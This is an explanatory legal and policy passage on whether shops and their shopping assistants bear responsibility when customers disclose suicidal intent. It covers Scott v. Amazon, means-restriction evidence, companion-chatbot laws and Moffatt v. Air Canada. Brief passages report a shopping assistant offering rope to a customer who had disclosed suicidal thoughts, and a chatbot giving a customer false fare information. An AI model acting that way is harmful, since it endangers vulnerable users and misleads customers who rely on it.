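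The hardest objection to answer is that people will stop disclosing that they are in crisis. According to figures Bond cites, 58% of vulnerable bank customers told none of their financial providers about their circumstances, often out of discomfort or embarrassment. The San Francisco Standard observed that part of AI's appeal to people with mental health issues is that it won't send the police to their home. If customers learn that mentioning a crisis leads to a frozen account and a police visit, they will keep quiet about it and buy the product anyway.

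Discouraging people from disclosing a crisis can outweigh the benefit of a better detector. Suppose a harsh system catches 95% of disclosures but leads half of the 100 people in the earlier example to say nothing, so it reaches about 48 of them. A milder system that catches only 60% of disclosures but deters nobody reaches 60. The shop should therefore keep the visible consequences small, explain them on its help page, and leave any call to the emergency services to a trained person who believes a life is in immediate danger.

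## Scott v. Amazon: a seller's duty when a product is bought for suicide

Between April 2020 and May 2021, four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a toxic chemical they had bought on Amazon's website. Their families sued the company in Washington, its home state, and on 19 February 2026 the state's Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed. Justice Whitener wrote the main opinion in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026).

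The case matters for shopping assistants because it concerns what a seller has to do when it knows that some customers buy a product to end their lives. All four customers used Amazon's ordinary shop, not a chatbot, and died more than two years before Amazon released Rufus.

The families say Amazon sold the chemical to anyone, without checking ages, although it had no household use in the form the customers bought. They say bereaved parents had been contacting Amazon customer service since 2018, and that members of Congress also wrote to the company. They also say the labels didn't explain how deadly the chemical was, and that Amazon had cropped one product photo so that shoppers saw no warning.

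The families also blame Amazon's automated recommendations. Amazon allegedly showed people who viewed the chemical other items that could assist a suicide, and later emailed them advertisements. When a customer typed the chemical's name, the search box allegedly suggested adding the word "suicide". The families also accuse Amazon of deleting reviews in which grieving relatives warned other customers. No jury has yet heard the evidence for these claims.

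### The taxi case that blocked the claims

To win a negligence claim, the families must show that Amazon owed its customers a duty of care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused the deaths. A duty of care is an obligation to be as careful as a reasonable person would be in the same position. It covers harm that a reasonable seller would foresee, even if the seller couldn't have predicted when it would happen or to whom.

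A careless seller can still escape liability if there was a superseding cause, meaning a later, independent act that breaks the legal link between the carelessness and the harm. In 1930, the Washington Supreme Court applied this idea in a widow's lawsuit against a taxi company, whose taxi had injured her husband before he died by suicide. She lost. The court held that his death was his own voluntary act, and that the company could be liable only if the injuries had caused delirium or an uncontrollable impulse.

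In 2024, a state appeals court accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care. But it held that the 1930 rule still applied, so the suicides broke the chain of causation and the families could not sue.

### A unanimous ruling before any trial

All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected that conclusion, as The Independent's *Amazon can be sued over suicides linked to chemical* reported. Whitener distinguished the taxi case from a 1971 case about a hospital that had known a patient was suicidal. That knowledge gave the hospital a duty to protect the patient, so the suicide attempt was not an automatic defence. The families similarly claim that Amazon knew of the risk before it sold the chemical. The court held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation, and that a jury should decide whether it was a foreseeable result of the sales.

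The ruling did not find Amazon liable. Amazon had asked for dismissal before trial, and at that stage judges must assume the families' allegations are true. They can dismiss a claim only if no facts could justify compensation. The lawsuit now returns to King County Superior Court, where the families must prove their allegations and Amazon can still argue that the customers misused the product.

The justices agreed on the result but not on all the reasons. Under the main opinion, the 1930 rule stands but does not control this case. Justice Mungia wanted to overturn the rule because he thinks people who end their lives act under such pressure that their choice is not legally voluntary. Justice Gordon McCloud would have let the jury decide in each case whether the choice was voluntary. Justice González, in a concurring opinion, focused on the recommendations. González compared them to putting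 the items together on a shelf and wrote that a jury could find such marketing reckless or even intentional if the families prove it.

Three weeks later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied the ruling to two more deaths in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), reviving claims that a trial judge had dismissed in 2023. The judges held that Washington law does not require the families to prove that the product was defective. They left it to the trial to determine whether a better warning would have changed one customer's decision. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the judges said they took no view on whether the claims would succeed.

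The families' law firm has brought ten lawsuits against Amazon over 29 deaths, according to C.A. Goldberg's *9th Circuit rules that Amazon owes a duty* (2026).

### How much a seller knows about its customers

Amazon argued that it had no duty to protect customers from obvious or known dangers. It also asked how often customers would have to misuse a product before a shop had to stop selling it. If a single report were enough, Amazon argued, juries could decide which well-made products a shop may sell. Whitener replied that Amazon was exaggerating the effect of a ruling that only let the case continue.

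Lawyers who defend companies disagreed with the decision. Reed Smith's *Scott if that isn't superseding cause then we don't know what is* acknowledges that it was unanimous but calls it "palpably wrong" and points out that the chemical has legitimate uses.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported Amazon in the state Supreme Court. Its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the United States Chamber of Commerce* argues that a seller is liable only if the product or its warnings are defective. It also objects to the families' use of negligent entrustment, a rule against handing a dangerous object to someone who is likely to misuse it. In 1982, for example, Washington's Supreme Court held that a gun shop owner could be liable for giving a gun to a visibly drunk man, who then shot someone.

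According to the Chamber, this rule requires knowledge about a specific person. A shop may know that a few buyers of baseball bats will hit somebody, but not which ones. Questioning every customer would be expensive and would wrongly turn some of them away. The Chamber adds that the task would be even harder for online shops, which have "no opportunity for direct physical observation of, or discussion with, customers".

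The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, argued the opposite. In its *Electronic Privacy Information Center Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs-Petitioners*, EPIC says Amazon often knows more about a customer than a shopkeeper would learn in conversation. Amazon records searches, clicks, time spent on each page and what people say to its smart devices, and uses this information to predict what they will buy. EPIC argues that courts should consider this knowledge when deciding whether Amazon was careful enough, and that a company shouldn't be able to use its data to sell more and then claim ignorance when a customer dies.

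EPIC argues persuasively that Amazon collects a lot of data on its customers, but it doesn't show that the data would have identified any of the four customers as suicidal. Searching every customer's clicks for signs of despair is also an odd remedy for a privacy group to suggest, and it would flag huge numbers of people who are not at risk.

The families have a simpler argument that doesn't depend on personal data. If the chemical has no household use, a purchase by a private individual is itself a warning sign, because few such buyers would have an innocent reason to want it. Amazon can dispute that at trial, and most products it sells are much more like rope, which many people buy for ordinary household use.

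### Taking the product off sale

Amazon limited sales of the chemical to business customers in 2022 and banned its more dangerous forms in November 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*. Washington passed a law in 2025 restricting sales of the chemical to verified businesses. Other shops had acted earlier. The families' lawyer told CBS News (*Lawsuit against Amazon over suicides linked to chemical can go to trial*) that eBay, Walmart and Etsy removed the chemical years ago, after realising that people were using it for suicide.

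Amazon can remove products quickly when it wants to, but in two cases it did so only after journalists had found the problem. EPIC cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation that found 4,152 listings for unsafe, banned or mislabelled products. Within hours of publication, Amazon had reworded or removed more than 2,300 of them. Years later, a reporter had his nieces, aged six and four, order blades and dangerous chemicals, and Amazon took those products down once he contacted the company.

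Removing a product protects customers who never mention their distress to anyone, and it doesn't require the shop to monitor them. But it may not save many lives if people switch to another method, which researchers call substitution.

Between 2008 and 2011, Sri Lanka banned three highly toxic pesticides that had caused many suicides. The bans are one of the best-measured tests of restricting access to means of suicide. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) compared suicide rates before and after they took full effect.

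| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | −4.3 |
| By any other method | 9.9 | 10.1 | +0.2 |
| All suicides | 18.3 | 14.3 | −4.0 |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. If everyone who would have died by pesticide had died by another method, the second row would have risen by 4.3. It rose by 0.2, about 5% of the fall in the first row. Some people may have switched to other methods or less toxic pesticides and survived, which would also count as a success for the policy.

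This comparison followed Sri Lanka over time, without a control group where the pesticides stayed on sale, so other changes, such as better hospital treatment, may have contributed to the fall. The effect was also large partly because pesticide suicides were common there. Banning a product rarely used for suicide could save lives without noticeably changing a country's suicide rate.

The result fits what clinicians know about how suicidal crises pass. It also fits an allegation in the Washington case that, after taking the chemical, all four customers sought help or otherwise showed they wanted to stop the poisoning.

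A national ban is much harder to get round than a ban by one shop. If Amazon removes a product, a customer can look elsewhere, but the search and delivery may take longer, and that delay can matter. A shopping assistant's refusal creates almost no delay if the customer can still find the product through the ordinary search box. The evidence from Sri Lanka therefore supports removing a product from sale, and perhaps holding an order for several days, far more than refusing in the chat alone.

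### If the customer had told the shop's assistant

None of the four customers is said to have told Amazon about their plans. A customer who discloses suicidal thoughts to a shopping assistant does tell the shop, or at least its software. This could make a later death easier to foresee. The argument is an inference from the Washington ruling, which does not discuss such assistants, and it has four premises:

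1. A seller must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from the products it sells.
2. What the seller knew about the danger before the sale helps determine whether the harm was foreseeable.
3. A disclosure to the shop's own assistant gives the seller knowledge about a particular customer.
4. The seller could act on that knowledge before the product leaves the warehouse.

If all four hold, a jury should more easily conclude that a suicide was foreseeable when the customer had disclosed the risk.

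Whitener directly supports the first premise, at least in Washington. The hospital case supports the second, because the hospital's duty came from what it already knew about the patient. The third would weaken two of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's main objections, because the shop would have information about a specific person and would have learned it in a discussion with the customer. The Chamber describes a Kansas case in which a store clerk sold a product to a buyer who had told the clerk he was legally barred from buying it. The Chamber treats that case as different from Amazon's because of what the buyer said.

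The first premise is weaker in other states. Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline on 3 December that the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled in favour of a local company that once sold the same chemical, so people cannot sue it over the deaths of customers who used the chemical for suicide. The ruling doesn't bind Washington courts, but it shows that a family's chance of reaching trial may depend on where they sue.

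New York's highest court took a narrow view of foreseeability in November 2026, when it voted four to three to uphold the dismissal of lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The victims' families argued that social media companies had helped to radicalise the gunman. The court held that they had not shown the shooting to be a foreseeable consequence of how Meta, Alphabet and Reddit designed their platforms, according to Associated Press' *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). The comparison with a suicidal shopper is limited, because the gunman killed other people. Caitlin Halligan, a judge in the majority, accepted that users harmed directly by an addictive design might have a claim, but distinguished them from people harmed by what those users later did, as WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) explains.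 The ruling is therefore a bigger obstacle for victims of a customer who intends to hurt someone else than for claims over a customer's suicide.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because a company may not "know" about a message that only its software has processed. A clerk who hears a customer describe a plan to die understands it, but a shopping assistant may process the same sentence without any employee seeing it. A court could decide that Amazon had reason to know because it built the system, stored the message and used the conversation to recommend products. Mungia's concurring opinion supports this view by saying that an online seller need not see a customer's vulnerability directly. But his opinion is not the court's ruling, and it concerned a chemical with a known history of misuse.

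Even if a company counts as knowing what a shopper told its assistant, the shopper's words may be only weak evidence of suicidal intent, such as a joke or a remark made weeks before the purchase. The evidence would be strongest if the shopper clearly stated that intent and, a minute later, asked for a product with few ordinary uses.

The last premise assumes that the shop could have responded reasonably. Suppose the assistant gives the customer a working helpline number, stops recommending dangerous products, and refuses to add them to the cart. The customer then closes the chat and buys one on the ordinary product page. A jury might decide that the shop took reasonable care, even though the customer's death was foreseeable. The family would also have to show that a better response would probably have prevented the death, and Amazon could reply that the customer would have bought the product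 somewhere else.

Another objection to making disclosures count in court is that a retailer could limit what it knows, and so reduce its legal risk, by making the assistant forget conversations or by switching off its crisis detector. A rule that covers what the seller had reason to know makes this less attractive, because a court can ask why a company that could have recognised an open statement of suicidal intent chose not to. A retailer should keep its detector running and write down in advance how it will respond to a crisis. That record would help show that the retailer took care, and the customer might get help in time.

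### Two laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers can avoid some of these uncertainties by requiring a crisis response directly. California and New York have done this for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation, friendship or romance. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

Under SB 243, an operator may run a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals each year. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up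 to $15,000 a day.

Both laws exempt customer-service bots. California's law excludes a bot "used only for customer service" or for a business's operational purposes, among other uses. New York's excludes a system that a business uses "solely for customer service" or only to give people information about its products and services.

The words "only", "solely" and "strictly" leave some room for argument. A shopping assistant that also chats about a customer's divorce, or remembers their birthday and asks how they feel, is doing more than customer service. But an assistant that lost the exemption would fall under either law only if it also met that law's definition of a companion. In California, the system must be capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In New York, it must simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier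 conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Most shopping assistants probably fail at least one of these tests. A general voice assistant that also sells things is a closer case, although California has a separate exemption for some smart speakers.

Extending the laws to shops would help with wrong or missing helpline numbers, but it might not have prevented the rope exchange. Rufus had already given the correct crisis line when it showed the rope, and an ordinary product link may not count as content about suicide. Neither law requires an operator to withhold a product or pause an order. A crisis law for retailers would need to cover what the software offers for sale after a shopper discloses suicidal thoughts.

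### Who is responsible for a bot's statements

General law already makes companies liable for some of what their bots tell customers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out giving the discount after the trip. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused.

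The tribunal rejected the airline's arguments that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that Moffatt could have read the linked page. It reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it, and that a customer has no reason to think one part of the site is more accurate than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning Air Canada had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt reasonably relied. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

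The same reasoning would apply well to an assistant that wrongly tells a customer that a product is safe for a particular use. It is less helpful after a customer discloses distress, because Moffatt lost money over a false statement, while even an accurate answer, such as a link to rope, may harm a suicidal customer. The decision also came from a small claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts.

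A shop in the United States might cite Section 230 in its defence. This federal law generally protects websites from liability for content that other people post. In the federal case against Amazon, the trial judge used it to block the claim about deleted reviews, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit notes that the families did not appeal that ruling. The protection looks weaker for answers written by the shop's own assistant, since no customer posted them. Answers that quote or summarise customer reviews are harder to classify.

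In Australia, the central rule is the Australian Consumer Law's ban on misleading or deceptive conduct by businesses. A business can break this rule without meaning to deceive anyone, so blaming a language model for making up the statement would be no defence. If an assistant told a customer in Queensland that anyone may legally replace a plug, the retailer could be responsible for that claim even though no employee wrote it.

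The law also guarantees that a product will be reasonably fit for a purpose the customer has made known to the supplier. A shopping assistant that asks "What will you use it for?" invites customers to state such a purpose. Terms and conditions can't exclude this guarantee, but it doesn't apply if the customer didn't rely on the supplier's skill or judgement, or if relying on it was unreasonable. A clear notice telling customers to consult a professional could therefore still affect whether the guarantee applies.

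The Act that contains the Australian Consumer Law generally bars damages for death or personal injury in claims based only on misleading conduct. So a customer injured after following a bot's wiring instructions would usually have to rely on a consumer guarantee or sue for negligence. A negligence claim would again depend on whether the retailer could have foreseen the harm.
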